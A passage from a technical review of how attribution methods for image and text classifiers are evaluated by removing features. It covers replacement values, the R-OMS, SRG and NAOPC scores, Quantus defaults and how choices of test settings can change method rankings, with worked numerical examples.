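The order flips at $r = -0.5$, where both falls are 3.0. The second feature has the larger weight, so its fall increases more as the replacement moves further away. Both rows are correct, because replacing with the mean measures each feature's contribution compared with an average input, while replacing with black measures it compared with a dark one.

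An explanation method can have a similar choice built in. Integrated gradients gives the scores 2.0 and 1.5 if its reference input is the mean, and 4.0 and 4.5 if its reference is black. In this model, the version whose reference matches the tester's replacement always does better on the test. A comparison of two methods may therefore be decided by which one happened to use the same colour as the test.

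Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage for Shapley values, which also need a replacement for absent features. They used ResNet-50, divided each image into 25 patches and compared four replacements under two scores. In six of the eight comparisons, the Shapley values that used the same replacement as the test scored best. In the other two, they came second by less than 0.002. In the main comparison, even the worst mismatched Shapley values beat every other method, so their lead there did not depend on matching.

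### What the linear case proves

Picard and colleagues put the dependence into two propositions about linear models, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. They take the deletion score to be the sum of the outputs after each of the $d$ removals, so lower is better. The first proposition replaces features with zero. Write $u_k$ for the feature that the tester removes at step $k$. It is then missing from that step and all later ones, which makes $d-k+1$ steps, so the score is

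$$D = d\,f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d-k+1)\, w_{u_k} x_{u_k}$$

The earliest removals have the largest multipliers, so the tester minimizes $D$ by removing the features with the largest $w_i x_i$ first. Four methods rank features this way in a linear model and are therefore optimal: the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients with a reference of zero, occlusion with zero, and RISE. The proof in the paper's appendix leaves out the minus sign, but its conclusion is correct.

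In the second proposition, the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature instead of replacing it. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best methods in this case are signed gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Both score each feature by its weight $w_i$, so they rank the feature with the largest weight first.

Here the sign does matter. The noise averages ½, so on average it raises the output by $w_i/2$ when it reaches feature $i$:

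$$\mathbb{E}[D] = d\,f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d-k+1)\, w_{u_k}$$

Adding noise to the features with the smallest weights first gives the lowest score, the reverse of what the proposition claims. In the two-feature example, adding noise to $x_2$ first gives expected outputs of 5.0 and 6.0, a total of 11.0. Adding it to $x_1$ first gives 4.5 and 6.0, a total of 10.5. Saliency gets the worse score because it puts $x_2$, which has the larger weight, first.

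The main point still holds after the correction, because the best order depends on $w_i x_i$ in one case and on $w_i$ alone in the other. But adding noise to a feature hardly counts as removing it, since the original value still contributes to the input. If the noise averaged zero, every order would have the same expected score. In their experiments, Picard and colleagues replaced pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them, so the second proposition does not describe what they did. Replacing a feature with noise that averages ½ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$ on average, which is the formula from the previous example with $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

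### Eleven replacements on ImageNet

Deep networks are harder to analyse, so Picard and colleagues tested the dependence by experiment. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated this with different replacements. Their set of eleven consists of:

- single colours: zero, the dataset's mean, its median, and a random colour;
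- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution;
- content from the image itself: its average colour, or its pixels shuffled either locally or across the whole picture;
- scrambled frequencies: a Fourier transform splits the image into waves, and the replacement shuffles either their strengths or their positions.

The deletion ranking changed substantially with the replacement, so a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing a replacement that suits it. The insertion ranking was much steadier, which might suggest that it is the better test.

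Picard and colleagues dispute that conclusion. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by comparing the network's internal activations with those for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly familiar.

Insertion starts from an emptied image, so the methods that restore something recognisable in the fewest steps do best. According to Picard and colleagues, this is why the choice of replacement has so little effect on the ranking of methods. If they are right, the ranking is stable because of how the network recovers from strange images, and its stability is not evidence that it is correct.

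This explanation fits the data but was not tested separately, for example by making the starting image more familiar and checking whether the ranking became less steady. The pattern is also weaker on other models. On a vision transformer with nine replacements, the insertion ranking did vary somewhat, and the deletion ranking was as unreliable as before.

### Removing information without leaving the distribution

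A good replacement should remove the information in a region while keeping the image similar to the network's training images. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both. The ones that lowered the network's raw class scores the most also produced the images least like the training images.

The raw scores are an imperfect measure of lost information, because they can all fall by the same amount without changing any probability. But a second check supports the claim that simple replacements aren't neutral. Picard and colleagues gave images made up entirely of replacement pixels to a version of ResNet-50, and for most replacements it confidently predicted some class, so an image that looks empty to a person can still contain evidence for the network.

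They therefore generate a replacement separately for each network. The method searches for an image that produces activations as close to zero as possible in the penultimate layer, the one just before the class scores. If it succeeds, only the constants in the last layer determine the output. To keep the image fairly natural, the method fixes the strength $r$ of each frequency at the average for the dataset and adjusts only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the waves line up:

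$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the frequencies back into an image and $f_\ell$ computes the activations in the penultimate layer. The tester runs the search once per network and uses the result for all photographs, so the replacement can't restore evidence from a particular picture as inpainting can. The images Picard and colleagues generated for nine networks differed widely.

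They report that their replacement balances removal and familiarity better than the others. They do not show that it makes the rankings of explanation methods steadier, which is what a tester would want. The search may also miss the best image, and even if the complete replacement produces near-zero activations, it may not behave neutrally when the tester mixes it with half a photograph.

### The R-OMS score

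Blücher and colleagues approached the same problem by asking which replacements a given network can cope with. They start from contradictory rankings of three common methods. The table lists the methods from best to worst for two replacements, patches from random training images and patches from a diffusion model:

| Replacement | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
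| Diffusion | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Integrated gradients is either the best or the worst of the three, depending on the replacement and the order of removal.

To characterise a replacement, Blücher and colleagues take the area under the curve for the random-order control, with the probability of the originally predicted class as the output:

$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathrm{AUC}(\pi)\right]$$

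The average weights all orders $\pi$ equally. R-OMS stands for "reference out-of-model-scope", where the reference is the original image. Despite the name, a high score is good, because the network still recognises the original class when random parts of the image are missing. A low score means that the replacement itself disrupts the network.

The test tracks the probability of the original class because the network's highest probability for any class can be misleading. If the removed features are replaced with a patch from another photograph that contains a duck, the network may assign a high probability to "duck". Black squares can similarly produce a high probability for "checkerboard". In both cases, the highest probability rises while the probability of the original class falls.

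Replacement by diffusion had the highest R-OMS scores. Patches from training images had low scores because they don't match the rest of the picture, even though each patch is natural by itself. Across the experiment, the choice of replacement affected R-OMS more than the number of patches, their shape or the network did.

The effect of a replacement also depends on the network. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s, one trained with a newer procedure that used heavily altered images. That network stayed confident about the correct class even when plain patches covered much of the picture. People can't tell from an altered image alone whether a network will handle it well.

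On a vision transformer, diffusion gave nearly the same R-OMS curve as leaving out the tokens, and the internal activations for the remaining patches were also similar. Leaving out tokens adds no artificial content, so this similarity counts in favour of diffusion. It makes it less likely that diffusion scores highly only because it paints the missing object back in, at least when patches are removed at random. Random removal does not test the problem in the husky example, which involves removing specific evidence.

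Blücher and colleagues consider a replacement more reliable if it has a high R-OMS, which means that the network retains its original prediction. Picard and colleagues instead want the class scores to fall, because this shows that information has been removed. A replacement that leaves the evidence in place would do well on R-OMS and badly on removal, so a high R-OMS alone is not a good enough reason to choose a replacement.

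### Symmetric relevance gain

The random-order control also limits how much a removal curve can reveal. Write MIF ("most influential first") for the area under the most-relevant-first curve, and LIF ("least influential first") for the area under the least-relevant-first curve. Blücher and colleagues subtract the control from each:

$$\mathrm{MRG} = \text{R-OMS} - \mathrm{MIF}, \qquad \mathrm{LRG} = \mathrm{LIF} - \text{R-OMS}$$

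MRG and LRG are the gains over chance when the most relevant and least relevant features, respectively, are removed first. Higher is better for both. With probabilities between 0 and 1, MRG can't exceed R-OMS and LRG can't exceed 1 − R-OMS. If the random-order control has an area (R-OMS) of 0.2, LRG can reach 0.8, but MRG can't exceed 0.2 even for a perfect explanation, because removing features in random order already destroys the prediction quickly.

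A disruptive replacement therefore makes explanations hard to tell apart when the most relevant features are removed first, and a gentle one does so when the least relevant are removed first. Consistent with this, the spread between methods rose with R-OMS in most-relevant-first order (correlation 0.88) and fell with it in least-relevant-first order (correlation −0.92).

Blücher and colleagues add the two gains to obtain the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG:

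$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{MRG} + \mathrm{LRG} = \mathrm{LIF} - \mathrm{MIF}$$

R-OMS cancels out, so the tester needs only the two removal curves. A random explanation scores zero on average, and the upper limit is 1 whatever the replacement. The directions for MIF and LIF are swapped in one of the paper's formulas, but the definition of SRG is correct. A good explanation has a low MIF and a high LIF, and so a high SRG. Blücher and colleagues note that Samek and colleagues discussed a similar measure in an appendix to their 2015 comparison, but later work did not take it up.

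They tested SRG on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 set-ups, one for each combination of five replacements, four numbers of patches and the two ResNet-50s. The replacements were the mean colour, patches from training images, a constant colour from the same image, Telea's inpainting and diffusion. In each set-up they ranked six explanation methods and a random order.

The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings in most-relevant-first order and 23 in least-relevant-first order, but only 7 with SRG. The SRG rankings differed only in how they ordered neighbouring methods near the bottom. SRG scores also varied less across set-ups. For LRP, the variance was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 with MRG and 0.0128 with LRG.

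SRG also gave sensible results with a replacement method that needs little computation. With Telea's inpainting and 25 patches, Shapley values scored up to 0.47, LRP 0.35, saliency 0.25, integrated gradients 0.23 and the gradient multiplied by the input 0.05. Most-relevant-first removal alone ranked them in the same order when a diffusion model, which needs much more computation, replaced the removed features, though Shapley values led LRP by only 0.01.

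### Whether SRG settles the matter

SRG removes the influence of the control's level but not every influence of the replacement, as the two-feature model shows. For an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first, replacing features with the mean gives a most-relevant-first curve of 3.5, 1.5, 0 and a least-relevant-first curve of 3.5, 2.0, 0. The difference between their averages is an SRG of about +0.17. With black, the curves are 3.5, −0.5, −5 and 3.5, −1.0, −5, and the SRG is about −0.17. The verdict flips as it did before because the replacement has changed how much each feature contributes.

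Picard and colleagues found that SRG still depended on the replacement in their own test, which used 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements on a ResNet-50. They write in the main text that SRG's stability did not hold entirely, but in the appendix they call SRG "as unstable as Deletion and Insertion". They show the changing rankings in a chart but give no count or measure of agreement, so it is hard to tell which description is more accurate.

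Picard and colleagues attribute the difference to the replacements, arguing that none of those used by Blücher and colleagues removed much information. This is doubtful for the patches from training images, because they made the network's confidence fall steeply. But the two sets of replacements do differ, since Picard and colleagues included noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies and left out inpainting.

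Small random differences in the scores will also produce more distinct rankings in the test with twelve methods than in the one with seven, because twelve methods can be ordered in about 479 million ways and seven in only 5,040. Blücher and colleagues also tracked probabilities, which keep SRG within fixed limits, whereas Picard and colleagues define their scores on logits, which have no such limits. Running the same methods with the same output on both sets of replacements would show how much of the disagreement comes from the replacements.

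## Setting patch size, output, sign and averaging

Besides choosing the replacement value, a tester has to decide how many pixels to remove at a time, whether to use the signs of the scores, which output to record, when to stop and how to average over images. These decisions can change which explanation ranks higher. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that choosing a criterion is not a neutral measurement decision.

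### Single pixels or patches

Removing single pixels uses all the detail in a heatmap, but it takes tens of thousands of passes through the classifier for one photograph. For a 224 by 224 image, removing patches of 8 by 8 pixels takes 784 steps, and removing patches of 32 by 32 takes 49.

Changing individual pixels can also produce adversarial examples, which look almost unchanged to a person but get a very different output from the network. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues explain that tiny effects at tens of thousands of pixels can add up to a large one. An explanation that finds the most sensitive pixels can therefore score very well without marking the parts of the object that the network recognises. The output does depend on those pixels, so the explanation isn't exactly wrong, but it is not what most users want from a heatmap.

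Removing whole patches reduces this problem because it destroys an entire region. But the tester then has to combine the pixel scores in each patch into a single score, and the choice of rule can change how the patches rank. Suppose one patch has scores of 9, 0, 0 and 0, and another has four scores of 3. Adding the scores ranks the second patch higher, 12 to 9, while taking the maximum ranks the first higher, 9 to 3.

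Removing whole patches also favours coarse heatmaps. An explanation that gets each patch's total right but scatters the scores randomly within it does as well as one that locates every pixel correctly. Occlusion has a further advantage if it uses the same patches and replacement as the test. It scores each patch by how far the output falls when that patch is replaced, so its top-ranked patch produces the largest first-step fall that any patch can produce.

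A tester can also group pixels by rank instead of location. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström do this in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), removing the next 28 or 224 pixels in the ranking at each step. This takes fewer passes without coarsening the heatmap, but the removed pixels may still be scattered, so it protects less against adversarial effects than grouping by location does. Larger groups also leave fewer points on the removal curve, which makes close curves hard to compare.

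For photographs of this size, patches of 8 or 16 pixels on a side are a reasonable compromise. The tester should repeat the comparison with one other size to see whether the ranking of methods changes.

### Signed or absolute scores

Some testers rank features by their signed scores and others by absolute value. *EvalAttAI* (2023), for example, ranks pixels by absolute value. Under this ranking, the test removes strong evidence against the class earlier, and removing it raises the output.

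A model that adds up four contributions of 5, 3, 1 and −4 has an output of 5. Removing the features in order of signed score gives the curve 5, 0, −3, −4, 0, with a mean of −0.4. Removing them in order of absolute score puts the −4 feature second and gives the curve 5, 0, 4, 1, 0, with a mean of 2.0. The attribution is correct in both cases, but the higher mean makes it look much worse when the signs are dropped.

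Absolute scores make sense if the aim is to find features that influence the output in either direction. The tester should then record the size of the change in the output rather than the fall.

Colour images raise the same issue within each pixel. If the red, green and blue channels score 4, −4 and 1, their sum is 1, but the sum of their absolute values is 9. In LRP heatmaps, a pixel's score is the sum of its signed channel scores. For gradient saliency, Samek and colleagues took a norm of the three channel derivatives in their 2015 comparison, which discards the signs.

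Keeping the signs is usually best if positive scores mean evidence for the class, as they do in LRP and integrated gradients. The sign of a plain gradient instead shows whether making the pixel brighter would raise the output, so a pixel with a negative gradient may still be evidence for the class.

### The class to follow

In 2015, Samek and colleagues explained and tracked the class the network predicted. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, instead describe pixel-flipping in terms of the correct class. The two choices differ only for images the network misclassifies.

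Suppose a network gives a photograph of a wolf a probability of 0.90 for "husky" and 0.08 for "wolf". The curve for "husky" shows whether the heatmap marks the evidence behind the mistake. The curve for "wolf" starts at 0.08, so it can fall by no more than 0.08 even with a perfect "wolf" heatmap. If the tester tracks "wolf" with a heatmap made for "husky", the curve will probably rise as the evidence for a husky is removed, and a good heatmap will score badly.

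The predicted class is the better default, because the explanation is meant to account for what the network did. The tester should use it for both the heatmap and the curve, and keep it fixed even if the prediction changes during the run.

### Raw score or probability

Papers also differ on which output to record for that class. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses the probability, like the original deletion test. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) uses the raw score, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes.

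Probabilities saturate: when the network is very confident, a large loss of evidence barely changes them. In a two-class model, the probability depends only on the margin $m$, which is the score of the explained class minus the score of the other:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

If the margin falls from 6 to 3, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.953. If the margin then falls to 0, the probability falls to 0.5. Both removals take away the same amount of evidence, but the second lowers the probability ten times as much.

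This can reverse a comparison. Suppose the margin is 6 and three features contribute 4, 3 and 1 to it, so removing all three lowers it to −2. The table compares the correct order with two imperfect ones.

| Order of removal | Margin after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Mean margin | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 (correct) | 6, 2, −1, −2 | 1.25 | 0.567 |
| 3, 1, 4 | 6, 3, 2, −2 | 2.25 | 0.738 |
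| 1, 4, 3 | 6, 5, 1, −2 | 2.50 | 0.710 |

The order 3, 1, 4 scores better than 1, 4, 3 on the margin but worse on the probability. The correct order scores best on both, because in an additive model it gives the lowest margin at every step. The choice of output therefore matters when the explanations are all imperfect, as they usually are in practice.

The raw score doesn't saturate, but it ignores the competing classes. The log-odds avoid both problems:

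$$\log \frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = S_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} \exp S_k$$

In a two-class model, the log-odds are the margin. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a few images with extreme values can dominate an average. The probability and the log-odds come from the same forward pass, so a tester can report both without running the model again. The probability is more relevant to users who see the system's confidence, and the log-odds are better for measuring how much evidence each removal took away. A heatmap made for one output may also rank features differently from one made for another, so the methods in a comparison should all explain the same output.

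Some tests record only the decision. *EvalAttAI* measures accuracy over 5,000 CIFAR-10 images as it removes 5% of the pixels at a time. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) measures how often the prediction flips. These measures are easy to interpret, but they don't reflect changes in confidence that leave the decision the same. For example, they stay the same when the margin falls from 6 to 0.1 but change when it falls from 0.1 to −0.1.

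### When to stop

The stopping point matters most when removal curves have different shapes. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues ran pixel-flipping on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP. All three did much better than a random order. Integrated gradients had by far the fastest initial fall, but its curve then flattened.

Samek and colleagues illustrate the reason with a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog. Removing the 10% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked most relevant eliminated most of the class score but left the picture looking almost intact. Integrated gradients had found the pixels the network was most sensitive to, but not the whole pattern it relied on. With occlusion and LRP, the score fell steadily until the evidence for the class had disappeared.

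A single area hides this difference, and the stopping point can decide which method wins. Here are two invented curves with similar shapes to those in the review:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, then stalling | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Steady | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

If the tester stops at 40%, the stalling curve has the lower mean, 0.58 against 0.68, but over the whole run the steady curve's mean is lower, 0.37 against 0.38.

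Running the test to the end avoids choosing a stopping point. Wickstrøm and colleagues do this and call it the standard approach, but they warn that an image with most of its pixels missing may be out-of-distribution. They mention stopping when the prediction changes as an alternative, although this adds another setting. The curves would also differ in length between explanations, so it would be better to compare the number of removals than the areas under them.

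The intended use of an explanation sometimes suggests when to stop removing features. For example, American creditors must send rejected applicants a notice listing the principal reasons for the decision, as Shanklin and colleagues discuss. A test of such an explanation could stop after removing as many features as the notice lists. When the use doesn't suggest a stopping point, the tester should publish the whole curve and give the area at two or three points, such as 10%, 30% and 100%. Stopping early in a most-relevant-first run tests only the top of the ranking, so a least-relevant-first run is then needed to test the bottom.

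Plots of AOPC against the number of steps are easy to misread. AOPC dips only if the output recovers, for example because the tester has reached features that count against the class. *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021) found that AOPC rose for 10 to 20 steps and then dipped, and attributed the dip to later pixels that matter less, whose small effects dilute the average. This dilution can't cause a dip, because the removals accumulate and removing an irrelevant pixel leaves the total fall unchanged. If the total falls are 0, 4, 4 and 4, their running average is 0, 2, 2.67 and 3, which keeps rising.

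### Averaging over images

If every run has the same number of steps, the area under the average curve equals the average of the individual areas. The tester still has to decide how to weight the images. With raw scores, images with higher initial scores have more influence.

Suppose one image starts with a raw score of 30 and another with 5. Removing the inputs that method A rates most relevant leaves scores of 15 and 5, while doing the same for method B leaves 24 and 0. The average fall is 7.5 for A and 5.5 for B, so A ranks higher. As a share of the original score, the falls are 50% and 0% for A, and 20% and 100% for B. B then ranks higher, because its average fall is 60% and A's is 25%.

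*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* divides each curve by the image's original score. Every curve then starts at 1, but the area under it can fall outside the range 0 to 1, because the score can rise above its starting value or drop below zero. The division is also unstable when the original score is close to zero, and it flips the curve when that score is negative. Probabilities avoid both difficulties, which is a good reason to prefer them for averages. It is also useful to report the share of images on which each method wins, because a few images can strongly affect an average.

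### Comparing different models

Raw areas from different models are not comparable, even if the tester uses the same settings for all of them. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with four small models. Each has four inputs, all set to 1, and an output of 1:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4 \\
f_2 &= 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4 \\
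f_3 &= 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4) \\
f_4 &= 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". Edin and colleagues average the fall in the output after each of the four removals and leave out the intact input. These are the lowest and highest scores that any ranking can achieve:

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
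| $f_1$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

A perfect explanation scores 0.75 on $f_1$ and 0.90 on $f_2$, because $f_2$ relies mostly on one feature. Interactions between features also affect the score. Removing $x_1$ does not change the output of $f_3$ while $x_2$ is present, but it immediately lowers the output of $f_4$ by 0.7, so the worst ranking for $f_4$ scores higher than the best ranking for $f_3$.

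Edin and colleagues correct for this by placing each score between the two limits:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The worst ranking now scores 0 and the best scores 1. An AOPC of 0.70 becomes 0.80 for $f_1$ and 0.64 for $f_2$. The paper's formula subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give scores between −1 and 0, but the pseudocode is correct.

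The limits are hard to find because the exact version tries every order of removing the features, and 12 features have about 479 million orders. But the output depends only on which features are missing, so these orders share $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ different inputs. A tester who stores the outputs needs at most 4,096 passes.

For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up orders one feature at a time and keeps only the best few at each stage. With $N$ features and $B$ orders kept, the search takes about $BN^2$ passes. They recommend doubling $B$ until the limits stop changing. $B = 5$ was enough for most of their datasets, but the news dataset AG-News needed 1,000. With $B = 5$, a text of 100 features took about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens about ten minutes. At the same $B$, dividing an image into 49 patches instead of 784 would reduce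 the number of passes from about 3 million to about 12,000. Beam search can miss the true limits, so an explanation may occasionally score above 1.

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. They also found eleven studies from leading conferences and journals that compared AOPC across models without such a correction.

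They measured the effect of normalising by comparing the rankings before and after it, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. On AG-News in most-relevant-first order, the correlation was 0.25 for the ranking of models and 0.90 for the ranking of attribution methods. Normalising usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods, but on one dataset, in least-relevant-first order, only the ranking of methods changed.

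For a single input and model, normalising cannot change the order of the methods, because it shifts and scales every score by the same amounts. It can change the order of their averages across inputs, since each input has its own limits. Edin and colleagues consider normalising unnecessary for ranking methods on one model but essential for comparing models.

Scores can still differ widely between models after normalising. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model processes text in a way that doesn't fit the methods' assumptions, but didn't test this.

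### The defaults in Quantus

Software sets many of these choices by default. The table lists the defaults of the Selectivity class in Quantus and the assumption behind each.

| Setting | Default | What it presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch size | 8 by 8 pixels | The evidence covers regions at least this large |
| Sign | Keep it | Positive scores mean evidence for the class |
| Normalisation | Divide by the maximum | Nothing about the order, which stays the same if the maximum is positive |
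| Replacement value | Black | Black carries no evidence |
| Output | Probability | Changes near certainty matter little |
| Class | Labels supplied by the user | The heatmap explains the same labels |
| Result | One curve per image | The tester will do the averaging |

The class works only on images and has no documented setting for stopping early. An 8 by 8 patch covers 0.13% of a 224 by 224 photograph but 8.2% of a 28 by 28 MNIST digit. According to the documentation, the original test used 4 by 4 patches, so reproducing it requires changing the default. Replacing patches with black is also a poor choice for images with a black background, where it may change nothing.

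The documentation's example departs from the defaults. It uses gradient saliency to explain digits, takes absolute values and turns normalisation off. It also passes the dataset's labels to the test, so it measures the output for the true class. To measure the output for the predicted class, the tester has to pass the model's predictions instead, both when producing the heatmaps and when testing them.

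### How much a tester can change the result

Wickstrøm and colleagues asked how far someone could push a comparison in a desired direction using only settings that are common in the literature. They compared LRP, gradient saliency and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets. On MNIST, they replaced uniform noise with blurring and obtained these areas, where lower is better:

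| Method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moved from last place to first. The choice of replacement was enough to reverse the result, as in the experiments on replacement values.

The full study varied three settings: the number of pixels removed per step (three sizes), the replacement (normal noise, uniform noise or blurring), and whether to normalise the attributions, giving 18 combinations. It used 1,000 images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), 500 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST and 100 photographs from ImageNet. LeNet, a small network, classified the images from the first three collections, and ResNet-18 classified the photographs.

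Wickstrøm and colleagues define two kinds of manipulation. The first, intra-manipulation, searches for the settings that give one method its best score, regardless of how other methods score. It lowered LRP's area from 25.20 to 7.86 on MNIST and from 129.61 to 41.48 on ImageNet. These falls may exaggerate the problem, because the size of the areas suggests that they treated each step as one unit wide. If so, removing twice as many pixels per step halves the number of steps and roughly halves the area, even if the explanation is no better.

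Inter-manipulation means searching for the settings that favour one method over its competitors. All the methods then use the same settings, so the number of steps alone cannot favour any of them. The table shows which method ranked first with the usual settings and after each attempt at manipulation.

| Dataset | Usual settings | Favouring LRP | Favouring saliency | Favouring KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
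| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

Any of the three methods could win on PneumoniaMNIST, although saliency and KernelSHAP won there by only about 0.4. Saliency stayed first on FashionMNIST and ImageNet whatever the aim, but manipulation could shrink its lead over the last-place method on ImageNet from 4.68 to 0.72. A dishonest tester can therefore sometimes choose the winner. An honest tester who tries only one combination could also get an unusual result without knowing it.

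As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The tester ranks the $M$ methods under every combination of settings in a set $A$, from 0 for the best to $M-1$ for the worst, and averages:

$$\mathrm{MRR}_m = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \frac{\mathrm{rank}_m(a)}{M}$$

Averaged over the four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. The paper describes 1 as the worst value, but with three methods the worst possible score is 0.67, and a method that ranked at random would average 0.33. All three are fairly close to chance. Some figures also look wrong. LRP averaged 0.21 on PneumoniaMNIST with zero standard deviation across settings, but a method with the same rank in every setting can only score 0, 0.33 or 0.67.

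The method has other limits, most of which Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge. It takes much more computation, since the tester must run every combination. The scores depend on which attribution methods are compared, so they are not comparable across studies. Ranks also don't reflect the size of the differences, so a tie broken by noise counts as much as a clear win.

A dishonest tester can also manipulate the result by choosing which settings to include, and even an honest choice can give some settings extra weight. For example, any normalisation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the removal curve unchanged, so testing with and without it counts the same test twice.

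Shanklin and colleagues suggest justifying each choice by the purpose of the explanation instead of averaging over all the common options. This works well when the purpose is specific, as with the credit notices. When a researcher compares methods for general use, no single purpose can justify the choices, and separate results for each combination are more informative than an average rank.

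## What a sharp drop shows about an explanation

If the output falls fastest under one of several explanations of a prediction, then with this replacement value, removing that explanation's top features together lowers this output faster than removing the top features of the others. Readers usually also want to know whether the ranking is correct, whether the scores have the right sizes, whether the top features decided the prediction, and whether those features are signs of the class in the real world. The drop doesn't establish any of this, even if the classifier handles altered inputs perfectly.

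### A perfect drop from a wrong ranking

Suppose a model has three inputs, all equal to 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. The model's score is $x_1 x_2$, so the first two inputs matter equally and the third is irrelevant. One explanation ranks the inputs 1, 2, 3, which is correct. Another ranks them 1, 3, 2, which puts the irrelevant input ahead of a relevant one. The table gives the removal curves for both rankings, and for a second model whose score is $\max(x_1, x_2)$.

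| Score | Ranking | Most relevant first | Mean | Least relevant first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |

In the product model, both explanations produce the fastest possible fall. The output reaches zero as soon as $x_1$ or $x_2$ is removed, so later steps can't show whether the rest of the ranking is right. Four of the six possible rankings start with one of these two inputs, so a random ranking has a two-thirds chance of a perfect score. Removing the lowest-ranked inputs first distinguishes the two explanations, because the wrong one ranks $x_2$ last.

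In the maximum model, the output stays at 1 as long as either $x_1$ or $x_2$ remains. Removing the most relevant features first therefore shows whether the explanation ranks both at the top, which removing the least relevant first doesn't show because $x_1$ is removed last under both explanations.

Both inputs to the product are necessary, just as "not bad" loses its meaning if either word is removed. Most-relevant-first removal gives the top score to an explanation that finds only one of them. The inputs to the maximum are redundant, like two dogs in a photograph that the classifier labels "dog". In this case, least-relevant-first removal gives the top score to an explanation that finds only one. A real classifier is likely to depend on features of both kinds, so a tester needs both orders. The symmetric relevance gain, which combines them, scores the correct ranking 0.25 and the wrong one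 0 in both models.

Redundancy also makes a correct explanation look bad at first. Removing $x_1$ from the maximum changes nothing, so someone who looked only at the first step would think $x_1$ was unimportant.

A removal curve shows the combined effect of all the features removed so far, so a sharp drop does not show which of them mattered. In the product model, for example, the ranking 1, 3, 2 brings the output to zero after two removals, even though $x_3$ contributed nothing to the fall.

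### The order of the scores and their sizes

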